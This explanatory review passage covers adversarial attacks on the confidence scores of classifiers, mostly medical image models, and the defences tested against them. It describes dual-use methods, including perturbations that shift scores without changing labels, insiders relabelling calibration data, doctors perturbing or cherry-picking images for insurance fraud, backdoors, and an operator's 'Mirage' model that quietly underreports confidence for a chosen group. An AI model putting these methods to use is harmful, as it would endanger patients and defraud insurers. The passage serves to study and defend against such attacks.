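The 2023 study included one test of ranking. It mixed 600 images from the network's ten categories with 900 images of things the network had never learned to recognise. Without an attack, the network used its uncertainty scores to reject most of the unfamiliar images. When the attack lowered the uncertainty of the unfamiliar images, the network rejected familiar ones first. In medicine, such an attack would remove a warning that matters most for patients unlike those in the training data.

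In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) treat all these attacks as variations on two, one that minimizes uncertainty and one that maximizes it. For each image, they estimate the lowest and highest uncertainty an attacker can reach. Every other attack produces a value within that range, so a narrow range limits them all. In their hospital example, an attacker with no medical knowledge could raise the uncertainty attached to every patient's data, and the hospital would order unnecessary further tests.

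### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The attack also works on models that write their answers. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four open-weight models on three collections of questions about everyday images. They had full knowledge of the models and changed only the image. They discarded any altered image that changed the written answer by even one character.

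They tested seven confidence scores calculated from the models' token probabilities and internal activations. Before the attack, the typical score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72–83% of the time in each of the 12 combinations of model and collection. After the attack, it did so at most 9% of the time.

For two of the seven scores, the team also tested an attacker who didn't know the right answers. This attacker lowered high scores and raised low ones, much like the random swap in the X-ray clinic. After the attack, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one only 26–46% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

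The researchers also set a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made it accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When the attack targeted the score used for the threshold, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers in all 12 combinations, so using the threshold was worse than having none. This also happened in 8 of the 12 combinations when the attack targeted a different score.

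The results have limits. A person looking closely could see the changes in a minority of the images. When the models wrote long answers, some internal scores in two of the four models still ranked answers better than chance, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues couldn't explain why those two models were more resistant. Their main results also leave out stated confidence, but *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested it and found that attacks increased GPT-4's ECE in most cases.

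Confidence attacks are harder when the attacker can't make very small changes. Dang and colleagues attacked networks that classify items by their links to other items, such as bank accounts connected by transactions. An attacker can add or remove a link but can't adjust it slightly, so a single change may flip the label. Directly adapting the image attack lowered confidence in 76 of 100 attempts. An improved version, which avoided links likely to flip the label, succeeded in all 100 and lowered confidence by an average of 0.36. The effect on calibration was smaller than with images. On one dataset, the ECE of a network corrected by temperature scaling rose from 0.055 to 0.135.

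An attacker can also interfere with deferral. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes perturbations that change which expert receives a case. One kind sends cases to less accurate experts, and another sends them to the attacker's associate, who earns more by handling more cases.

None of these experiments tested a confidence attack on medical images. The geometry doesn't depend on what an image shows, and many medical classifiers use the same kinds of network, so the attack would probably work on them too, but these experiments don't show how strong it would be. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) perturbed images from 11 medical collections to test a mathematical limit on miscalibration. However, it used standard attacks that can change the label as well as the score, so its results don't isolate the effect of changing confidence alone.

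## How exposed are medical systems to such manipulation?

An attacker who has a copy of a medical image classifier and can alter the images it reads can easily manipulate it. An attacker without a copy has to build an imitation, and success depends on how closely it matches the original. Most attack experiments in medicine changed the diagnosis but didn't record the effect on the confidence score, so the evidence on confidence attacks in medicine is largely indirect. Some people could distort a score without breaking into any system, because they already submit the images, supply the data or run the software.

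### Who could distort a score, and why

The harms in this table assume a clinic that acts on high scores and sends low-scoring cases to doctors.

| Who | Access required | Harm from a falsely high score | Harm from a falsely low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider in the image archive or network | Permission to overwrite images, plus a copy or imitation of the classifier | Nobody reviews a missed disease | Doctors face an overloaded reading queue |
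| Insider, such as a technician | An ordinary login, perhaps also to the calibration files | Nobody reviews a chosen patient's missed disease | A chosen patient waits longer |
| Supplier of training or calibration data | A way to add or relabel cases | Overconfidence affects every later patient | Ordinary cases go to doctors |
| Doctor or patient with a billing motive | Control over the images they submit | An insurer pays for needless surgery | An insurer pays for needless tests |
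| Operator of the model | The network itself | Fewer cases get a doctor's review, which saves money | Chosen patients don't get a decision |

Billing fraud is an old problem in medicine. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) cite a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. They suggest that an insurer might respond by requiring software to confirm from a photograph that surgery is necessary. A dishonest doctor could then alter the photograph to get the surgery approved. Borderline lesions would suit this best because experts already disagree about them.

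A confidence threshold could make this fraud easier. Suppose the insurer pays only if its software labels a lesion "melanoma" with at least 90% confidence, and the doctor's photograph already gets that label with 85% confidence. The doctor only has to raise the score by five percentage points. Submitting a photograph of someone else's melanoma would be simpler, but medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare the photograph with the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation of the patient's own photograph wouldn't affect that check.

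The doctor might not need a perturbation. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, expects that doctors would hesitate to send an obviously fraudulent image but that many would be comfortable picking the most favourable of several real ones, which requires no knowledge of the network. If each photograph of the lesion had an independent 20% chance of scoring at least 90%, five photographs would give the doctor a 67% chance of getting at least one that did (1 − 0.8^5). The real gain would be smaller because photographs of one lesion tend to get similar scores.

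Insurers can have the opposite motive. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that must cover eye surgery whenever software confirms diabetic eye disease, and that alters mildly positive images to pay for fewer operations. They also imagine a drug company altering the scans that decide whether its trial succeeds.

An outside attacker first needs access to the images. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Anyone could read those images, which would help an attacker train an imitation of a hospital's classifier. To change a patient's score, though, the attacker also has to overwrite the image before the classifier processes it, and read access to a server doesn't necessarily include permission to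 change its files.

### Why medical images proved easy to attack

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues trained three networks, one each to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, air around a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. They then altered each test image to push the network towards the wrong answer, using changes too faint for a person to see. In one version of the attack, they had full knowledge of the network. In the other, they worked out the changes using a separately trained network of the same design.

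| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Average confidence before | 90.4% | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy, attacker with full knowledge | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Accuracy, attacker with a stand-in | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Average confidence | 90.9% | 92.6% | 92.0% |

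A confidence threshold would not have stopped the attacker with full knowledge, because the networks gave their wrong answers almost 100% confidence. When the attacker used the stand-in, average confidence stayed within four percentage points of the original, so a hospital monitoring only that average would probably not have noticed the attack.

The attacks were designed to flip diagnoses, but on some images they affected only confidence. Before any tampering, the networks were already wrong on between 5% and 12% of the images. Pushing those images towards the wrong answer left their labels unchanged and could only raise the networks' confidence in them. If the reported averages cover all the test images, as they appear to, they could round to 100.0% only if confidence in these existing errors averaged at least 99%. An attacker with full knowledge of a medical classifier can therefore push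 its confidence in its own mistakes close to 100%. The study doesn't report confidence for existing errors separately, so it doesn't show how well an attack using a stand-in would do this.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested a visible patch that an attacker can add to any image. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the patch reduced accuracy to 0.3% or less on all three kinds of image. For comparison, they added patches made from real images of the opposite diagnosis, and accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. They suggest that an eye doctor could fix such a patch to the camera lens, which would alter every photograph before it reached a computer. This would work only if nobody looked at the photographs, because the patch would be visible in them.

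Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how small the changes to an image could be. Using full knowledge of the networks, their three strongest attacks cut accuracy to below 1% on the same three kinds of image without changing any pixel by more than 1/255 of the brightness scale, about one step in an ordinary digital image. The paper compares this with a figure of more than 8/255 for everyday photographs. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the attacks on photographs had to produce one particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success on the medical images.

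Ma and colleagues attribute this vulnerability more to the networks than to the images. Developers usually take a large network built to recognise a thousand kinds of object and retrain it to distinguish between two diagnoses. The retrained network has far more capacity than the task needs, so a tiny change in the image can abruptly change its output. Medical images also contain fine textures that cause the network to respond to areas unrelated to the disease. Finlayson and colleagues add that hospitals take images from standard angles under standard conditions, so an attacker doesn't have to allow for changes in lighting or viewpoint, as someone attacking a self-driving car would.

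The same study found that simple detectors could separate altered medical images from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 98%. However, those attacks aimed to flip the label, and the attacker did not try to avoid detection. An attack on the confidence score may need a smaller change, which could be harder to detect. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC but not confidence.

### How much the attacker has to know

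Bortsova and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker had no access to the target network and couldn't send it images, and so had to use a stand-in network. The table shows the target's AUROC, averaged over two network designs and two attack methods. The target was pretrained on ImageNet, as many medical classifiers are.

| Attacker's stand-in | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
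|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same design, also trained on ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different design, also trained on ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Same design, not trained on ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different design, not trained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On the retinal photographs, attacks made with a stand-in network that had the same design and early training as the target completely reversed the target's ranking, while attacks made with one that differed in both did little damage. A likely reason is that networks keep much of what they learned from ImageNet, so two networks trained on it share weaknesses. The pattern was weaker on tissue images, where ImageNet training hadn't improved the classifier.

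All the networks in the table learned from the same medical images. When Bortsova and colleagues trained the stand-in on a different half of the collection, attacks between networks of the same design became substantially less effective on all three kinds of image. They point out that earlier medical studies, including the one from 2018, had given the attacker exactly the target's training data. Those results are therefore close to the most an attacker could achieve without access to the network. A product that combines a well-known design, ImageNet training and a public collection of X-rays is much easier to imitate than one trained on a company's private images.

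A malaria study reached a similar result with newer networks. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested classifiers meant for portable microscopes on 27,558 images of red blood cells. Their main network, a transformer compressed to about a quarter of its original size, was right about 98% of the time. An attack with full knowledge of the network reduced this to 0%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When the attacker used a stand-in network of a different design, accuracy was still 81%, even though the attacker could change each pixel by about three times as much.

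The malaria study also shows how a weak test can make a network look safe. A simple attack that calculated its changes in a single step left the compressed transformer with 68% accuracy and the uncompressed one with 15%, so compression seemed to protect the network. The attack that reduced accuracy to 0% took 20 small steps. Hasan and colleagues checked whether compression affected calibration, but they didn't measure calibration under attack.

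An attacker who can send images to the target and see its answers doesn't need a stand-in model. Many hospital programs run as online services, so any user with a login might have this access. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) tested this kind of attack on a network that outlines lumps in the thyroid gland. The attack sent the network up to 500 versions of each image and, using only the outlines it returned, kept the changes that made them worse. The changes imitated speckle, the grain that is normal in ultrasound, and were strongest near the edge of the lump.

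Dietrich and McShannon scored each outline by its overlap with a radiologist's, where 1 is a perfect match. On 31 lumps, the ultrasound-specific attack lowered the average from 0.76 to 0.47. A general-purpose attack with the same number of attempts lowered it only to 0.75, so knowing how ultrasound images look helped a great deal. The ultrasound-specific attack also used the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker probably wouldn't have, to judge which changes did the most damage. The study didn't measure confidence or ask anyone whether the altered images looked suspicious.

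### Would a doctor notice?

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that rebuilds an X-ray with an image generator instead of adding a pattern of noise. The generator receives the original X-ray and the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word. The attack adjusts the meaning of t until the rebuilt X-ray fools the classifier, which requires full access to the classifier. Pal and colleagues also consulted a clinician. The table shows the AUROC of three networks before and after the attack.

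| Network | Partly collapsed lung only | Many chest diseases at once |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.79 → 0.39 | 0.83 → 0.49 |
| ResNet | 0.76 → 0.56 | 0.78 → 0.45 |
| EfficientNet | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.44 |

Five of the six results after the attack are below 0.5, worse than random scores would achieve, so the attack disrupted the ranking as well as the labels. Pal and colleagues didn't report how confident the networks were in their wrong answers, so a clinic can't tell from this study how many of those answers a confidence threshold would have caught.

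The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered X-rays in the single-disease task and 73.8% in the task with many diseases. Where the reading changed, some of the alterations may have changed the visible signs of disease, which would have given the classifier some reason to change its answer too. Pal and colleagues don't report how often the clinician would have changed a reading after seeing the same unaltered X-ray twice, and they recommend repeating the test with several radiologists.

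An unchanged reading suggests that a doctor who reads an altered X-ray will usually still make the same diagnosis, but this protects patients only if a doctor reads the X-ray. A clinician whose reading is unchanged may still have noticed the tampering.

### Poisoned training and calibration data

Poisoning means corrupting the data that developers use to build a model. Someone who supplies that data can distort scores without altering any patient's image. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes one form, the backdoor, in which a network behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger and then gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. The paper also describes 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues, in which poisoned training data caused a system to refuse many inputs and pass them to a fallback. In a clinic, the fallback would be a doctor,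 so this attack would lengthen the queue of images waiting to be read.

Calibration data may be an easier target because there is so little of it. Suppose a clinic fits a temperature on 115 labelled images, roughly the number Albzour and Lam used, and the network gets 112 of them right. If an insider relabels the other three to match the network's answers, the network appears to make no errors. The best temperature is then zero, as Mattei and Loureiro warned, and every score becomes 100%. The clinic would notice that quickly, but relabelling only two of the three would raise the scores less and attract less attention.

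The same method could defeat a statistical guarantee. A clinic might require 59 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 5%. If the true rate is 10%, about six of the 59 should be errors, and an insider would have to hide only those to pass the check. These calculations don't show how easily anyone could access the labels, but they do suggest that a hospital should guard its calibration files as carefully as the network.

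### The deferral rule and stated confidence

Some systems use a separate network, called a rejector, to decide whether a model or a doctor handles each case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* describes attacks on the rejector alone. Suppose the rejector scores the doctor 2.3 and the diagnostic model 2.0 for an X-ray, so the X-ray goes to the doctor. Altering the image to lower the doctor's score by 0.2 and raise the model's by 0.2 sends the X-ray to the model instead. Making the diagnostic model and its confidence score robust wouldn't prevent this, because the rejector calculates its own scores from the image.

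Language models can be manipulated through text. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* reports that altered inputs cut average stated confidence by up to 30%, in tests that included medical questions. The attacks often changed the answers as well as the confidence. The tests used GPT-4o and other models of its generation or older, so current models may respond differently.

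### An operator who lowers confidence on purpose

The operator of a model can change the network itself. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to turn away a certain group of applicants without rejecting them. It alters its model to report low confidence about them, then sends them through a long and demanding review. Many give up, and regulators see few rejections. A dishonest insurer or clinic could do the same to patients who are expensive to treat, although the study doesn't test a medical case.

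Rabanser and colleagues call their version of this attack Mirage. It trains the network normally on most people. For the chosen group, it trains the network to spread its probabilities almost evenly, with a small advantage for the correct label. With K categories, the target probabilities are

ε + (1 − ε)/K for the correct label, and (1 − ε)/K for every other label,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the advantage. With two categories and ε = 0.2, the correct label gets 0.60 and the other gets 0.40. The network still gives these patients the right diagnosis, so a check of its accuracy finds nothing wrong. But in the hypothetical X-ray clinic, where the threshold is 0.9, every one of them would have to wait for a doctor.

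The proposed remedy, Confidential Guardian, relies on Mirage making the network underconfident about the chosen group. An auditor supplies labelled reference cases, the operator runs the network on them, and the two check whether the calibration error is below a public limit. The operator could cheat by running an unmanipulated network for the audit or by inventing the scores. To prevent this, the method uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that can show the scores came from the deployed network without revealing the network's weights. Rabanser and colleagues report that the method detected Mirage effectively in their experiments.

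Such an audit can work only if the reference cases include enough of the targeted group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference patients belong to that group, and the network is right for 95% of them but gives them all a confidence of 0.60. The gap of 0.35 adds at most 0.0175 to expected calibration error. If the network also gives 200 other patients a confidence of 0.60 and is right for 60% of them, its accuracy for all 250 is 67%. The gap then shrinks to 0.07, which could pass for ordinary miscalibration. The auditor would find the large gap only by checking the targeted group separately.

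Failing the check doesn't prove bad intent either, because a network that nobody tampered with could fail if label smoothing had made it underconfident. An auditor would still have good reason to ask the operator for an explanation.

### How likely is a real attack?

In 2019, the threat was mostly hypothetical. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) warned that a small change to an input could make a medical system confidently reach a wrong conclusion. AuntMinnie's *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?* reported at the time that advanced attacks had "yet to be found" in healthcare AI. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) wrote that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant real-world impact.

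Those statements are more than seven years old, so they can't show whether anyone has attacked a clinical system since. The 2026 studies still discuss the danger as a possibility. Hasan and colleagues call it a "theoretical adversarial threat", and Pal and colleagues describe what an attacker could do in theory. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a hospital would struggle to recognise a confidence attack without an untouched copy of the image to compare it with.

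In his FAQ, Finlayson wrote that adversarial attacks are "nowhere close" to being the biggest concern in medical machine learning, and he ranked other problems, including changes in patients and data, above them. Simpler fraud is arguably a bigger worry too. Doctors who want more money from an insurer can already choose billing codes that pay better, a practice AuntMinnie described as rampant. In 2019, Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator that used image software to approve claims, so a dishonest doctor would have gained nothing by altering an image.

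An outsider who breaks into an image archive also has more profitable options than changing confidence scores. Stealing the images or locking the hospital out of them can bring in a ransom, whereas distorting a score earns nothing by itself. An attacker could also act out of malice, but Finlayson notes that people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few seemed motivated to do it.

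A confidence attack is also a poor way to harm a particular person, because it can only keep a doctor from catching a disease that the classifier has already missed. In the X-ray clinic, 84 of 1,000 patients have a wrong answer that would normally go to a doctor, so an attacker with one victim in mind would have about a one in 12 chance that the classifier had made a suitable mistake.

The main argument for taking confidence attacks seriously is that they could go undetected for a long time. A hospital finds out about ransomware at once, and a false billing code leaves a record that an investigator can compare with the patient's notes. After a confidence attack, an investigator would find a classifier that had made wrong predictions with high confidence, which also happens without an attack. For example, the transformer that missed liver tumours gave probabilities close to 1 on scans that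 nobody had tampered with.

Secrecy matters most to someone who profits from distorted scores month after month. A doctor who submits images for payment or a company that runs the model fits that description better than an outside hacker does. The doctor and the company already have the access they need, and each could offer an innocent explanation. The doctor could say that the most favourable photograph was the clearest one, and the company could say that its model's scores were conservative.

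## Which defences protect the confidence score?

No tested defence fully protects the confidence score. Recalibration gives almost no protection. Training a network on altered images limits how far an attacker can move a score, but it often makes the network less accurate and its scores on unaltered images too low. Certificates can prove a limit on the movement, but usually only for very small perturbations. A clinic may catch more attacks with checks outside the model, such as rereading a random sample of accepted cases.

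### Recalibration

Developers fit corrections such as temperature scaling to unaltered images, but an attack changes how often answers with a given score are right. In the hypothetical X-ray clinic, a perfect correction would give the 800 accepted cases a score of 0.98 and the 200 deferred cases 0.58. Suppose an attacker then moves 40 wrong answers from the deferred group to the accepted group and 40 right answers the other way. The scores for the two groups are still 0.98 and 0.58, but 93% of the accepted answers and 78% of the deferred ones are now right, so expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.08.

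Refitting the correction on the attacked cases would change the scores to 0.93 and 0.78 and bring ECE back to zero. The clinic would still accept the same 800 cases, including 56 errors, because 0.93 is above its threshold of 0.9.

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against their maximum miscalibration attack, which raises the scores of wrong answers and lowers those of right ones. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 network on the CIFAR-100 photographs.

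| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on confidence attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |

Compression scaling and training on confidence attacks are the team's own proposals. Compression scaling moves low scores into a narrower, higher range. It assumes that a good classifier is usually right, so an attack does most of its damage by lowering scores.

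The improvement in ECE is misleading for a clinic that defers cases. Suppose an attacker has given the X-ray clinic's 900 right answers a score of 0.5 and its 100 wrong answers a score of 1. ECE is 0.55. Moving the scores to 0.85 and 0.95 respectively lowers ECE to 0.23, but every wrong answer still scores above every right one, so a threshold of 0.9 accepts only wrong answers.

### Detecting altered images

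Software that detects tampering is much worse at finding attacks on the confidence score than attacks on the label. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on CIFAR-100. The first two examine the network's internal responses to an image, and the third looks for unusual frequency patterns. The table shows each detector's AUROC for distinguishing altered from unaltered images, where guessing would give 50%.

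| Detector | Attack on the label | Underconfidence attack | Overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 90.1% | 54.2% | 63.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| SpectralDefense | 100% | 70.5% | 52.3% |

These attackers could see only the network's scores. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the detectors did better on overconfidence attacks, with AUROCs from 88.7% to 96.7%. This may be because the attack kept altering images more than it needed to. An attacker who stopped as soon as the score passed a clinic's threshold might be harder to detect.

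Even the best detector in the table would create a lot of work through false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of altered images and wrongly flags 20% of unaltered ones, which roughly matches its accuracy on underconfidence attacks. If an attacker alters 80 of the clinic's 1,000 X-rays, the detector flags 64 of them and 184 unaltered ones. If the attacker alters only one X-ray, the detector still raises about 200 false alarms.

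### Ensembles and hidden scores

Averaging networks of different designs partly protects the confidence score, because a perturbation tailored to one network affects the others less. Obadinma and colleagues averaged a ResNet-50 and a transformer, then attacked the pair with perturbations computed on the transformer alone. An underconfidence attack lowered average confidence from 92.0% to 70.8%, or to 63.7% when the attacker had full knowledge of the transformer.

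In that stronger attack, ECE was only 0.048. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so if both figures are right, the pair's accuracy must have fallen below 70%. The attack preserved the transformer's labels but not the pair's. A clinic that monitored accuracy would notice the drop, whereas a pure confidence attack would leave accuracy unchanged.

Another defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, adjusts the scores a model returns so that they mislead anyone using them to refine a perturbation. After the maximum miscalibration attack, it kept ECE to 0.225 on CIFAR-100 and 0.071 on traffic signs. It probably wouldn't stop an attacker who develops the perturbation on a stand-in network without querying the target.

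A clinic could also hide the scores. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) warns that well-calibrated scores may help attackers choose targets, and suggests using them only inside the system to route cases. Doctors would then lose information that might help them judge an answer, and hiding the scores doesn't stop stand-in attacks.

### Adversarial training

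In adversarial training, a developer repeatedly alters the training images to fool the network, then trains it to label the altered images correctly. This is usually meant to protect the label, but Ledda and colleagues argue that it also protects the uncertainty estimate. To lower a score, an attacker has to move an image towards the decision boundary, and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach. Raising a score to a given level is also harder, because the network's scores start lower.

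Their proof covers two categories and assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between network and attacker. If a label's true probability is z and an attacker can move the score by β, the best score for the network to give is

z − β(2z − 1).

If the true probability is 0.90 and an attacker can move the score by 0.10, the score before the attack is 0.82. The attacker can then push it anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92, so even an overconfidence attack exceeds the true probability by at most 0.02.

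Part of this protection comes from giving ordinary patients scores that are too low, and recalibration would remove that part. If a developer used temperature scaling to raise the unaltered score from 0.82 to 0.90, the same attack would produce a score of 0.97.

Ledda and colleagues attacked 23 adversarially trained networks. Before the attack, 21 were underconfident on average, and only 9 were overconfident after an overconfidence attack. One network was 86% accurate but had an average confidence of about 47%, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.9 would defer most of the network's answers. Another seemed almost immune, but the team marked that result as unreliable because the network's design can obscure the gradients that such attacks follow.

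That study had no ordinarily trained networks for comparison. Emde, Pinto and colleagues tested both kinds of network in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), using four attacks that changed confidence but not predicted labels. The table shows ECE before and after the most damaging attack.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
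| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 → 0.188 | 0.207 → 0.256 |
| ImageNet | 0.037 → 0.472 | 0.090 → 0.135 |

Adversarial training helped greatly on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated without an attack than the ordinary network was under attack.

Deferral depends on ranking predictions by uncertainty, and later work found that adversarial training can make this ranking worse. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many training methods and found that several made networks more accurate under attack but worse at assigning high uncertainty to their errors. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also found that attacks on uncertainty exploited poor calibration in an adversarially trained network that resisted standard attacks.

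Sournac and colleagues propose a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each category. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities. Evidence of 17 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy gives 18/20, or 90% for pneumonia. Evidence of 8 and 0 gives 9/10, also 90%, but from half the total. During training, the method searches for the perturbations that change the evidence most and trains the network to resist them. They report a better combination of accuracy and ranking than earlier methods.

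*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) also made calibration part of the training, for a model that matches images with text. Under strong attacks, the model was more accurate and had a lower ECE than existing alternatives.

Adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to attacks on unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues tested six of these networks on a mix of familiar photographs and photographs from categories missing from the training data. The networks gave an unfamiliar image higher uncertainty than a familiar one 82–84% of the time. After an attack lowered the uncertainty of the unfamiliar images, the rate fell to 64–68% for five networks and to 35%, worse than chance, for the sixth. In a clinic, an unfamiliar image might show a disease that the classifier was not trained on.

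### What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate is a mathematical bound on how much a model's output can change under any perturbation up to a given size. Unlike a test against known attacks, it also covers attacks not yet invented. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) distinguishes certificates for the label from certificates for the confidence. A label certificate does not protect the confidence score, because the score can fall from 0.93 to 0.51 while the label stays the same.

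Randomised smoothing can provide both kinds. The software adds different random noise to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's outputs. A small perturbation barely changes the range of noisy copies, so it can't change the average much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has size R, a standard result limits a score s to the range

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + R/σ),

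where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

With σ at 0.25 and R at 0.1, an attacker can raise a score of 0.90 to at most 0.954. A clinic that raised its threshold to 0.954 would therefore never accept a case whose unaltered score was below 0.90, even without knowing which images an attacker had altered. But it would also defer unaltered cases that score between 0.90 and 0.954. The method is also slow because it needs many noisy copies of each image. Emde and colleagues used 100,000.

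A perturbation of size 0.1 is very small, since changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale X-ray by one brightness step out of 255 gives a size of 0.88. To cover a change that size with the same noise, the clinic would need a threshold above 0.999999 and would accept almost nothing. More noise would allow a lower threshold but make the classifier less accurate.

Emde and colleagues use limits on individual scores to bound calibration across a whole set of cases. For the Brier score, the worst case gives each right answer its lowest possible confidence and each wrong answer its highest. Suppose the X-ray clinic's accepted cases score 0.98 and its deferred cases 0.70. The smoothing certificate above limits these to 0.95–0.99 and 0.55–0.82. The worst possible Brier score is

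(784 × 0.05² + 16 × 0.99² + 116 × 0.45² + 84 × 0.82²) / 1,000 = 0.098,

compared with 0.067 without an attack. This is a true upper bound as long as the labels can't change.

ECE is harder to bound because changing a score can move a case into a different confidence group. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the combination of scores and groups that gives the largest ECE. The search can miss the worst case, so it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. The table shows the lowest estimates among CIFAR-10 networks whose certified accuracy (the share of answers that are right and provably can't change) is close to the best. The last column gives the better result from two methods that train networks on perturbations chosen to damage calibration.

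| Perturbation size | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The new training helped most with larger perturbations, for which the worst case was still very bad. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1–2%.

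Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a label certificate doesn't show whether the label is right or whether someone has already altered the image. They add that certificates can guide an attacker's search, so only trusted users should see them.

### CalCErt: a bound for medical classifiers

CalCErt, the method Fillioux and colleagues developed, estimates the worst calibration gap in each confidence group without retraining the network. The gap under attack is the difference between accuracy A(δ) and average confidence P(δ), where δ is the perturbation. Writing Â and P̂ for the accuracy and average confidence measured on unaltered images, the triangle inequality gives

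|A(δ) − P(δ)| ≤ |Â − P̂| + |A(δ) − Â| + |P̂ − P(δ)|.

CalCErt measures the first part directly. For the second, it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For the third, it multiplies the perturbation size R by L, the steepest rate at which confidence changes for any covered image in the group. With m cases and 95% confidence, the bound is

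calibration gap + √(ln(2/0.05) / 2m) + L × R.

For a group with a gap of 0.05, 200 cases, a sensitivity of 1.5 and a perturbation size of 0.1, this is 0.05 + 0.096 + 0.15, or about 0.30.

Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt's bound on calibration error using 11 collections of medical images, with random noise and four standard attacks. On the eight collections where the test images resembled those used to compute the bound, it held in 90–99% of confidence groups for transformers. Two simpler methods used the calibration error measured on altered images as the bound, and their bounds mostly held in fewer than half of the groups. CalCErt did worse on the other three collections, which had distribution shift, and its bound held in only 23–57% of groups for a ResNet-18.

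Those results don't prove that the bound always holds. Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for the difference between the 200 sampled cases and the population they came from, not for a fall in accuracy caused by an attack that changes the labels. If an attack flipped half the right answers in a group, accuracy could fall from 95% to about 48%, but the sampling term would still be 0.096. This problem doesn't arise with a pure confidence attack, because the labels stay the same. The four attacks tested were standard ones that can change labels, so the bound probably held mainly because it was loose and the perturbations were small.

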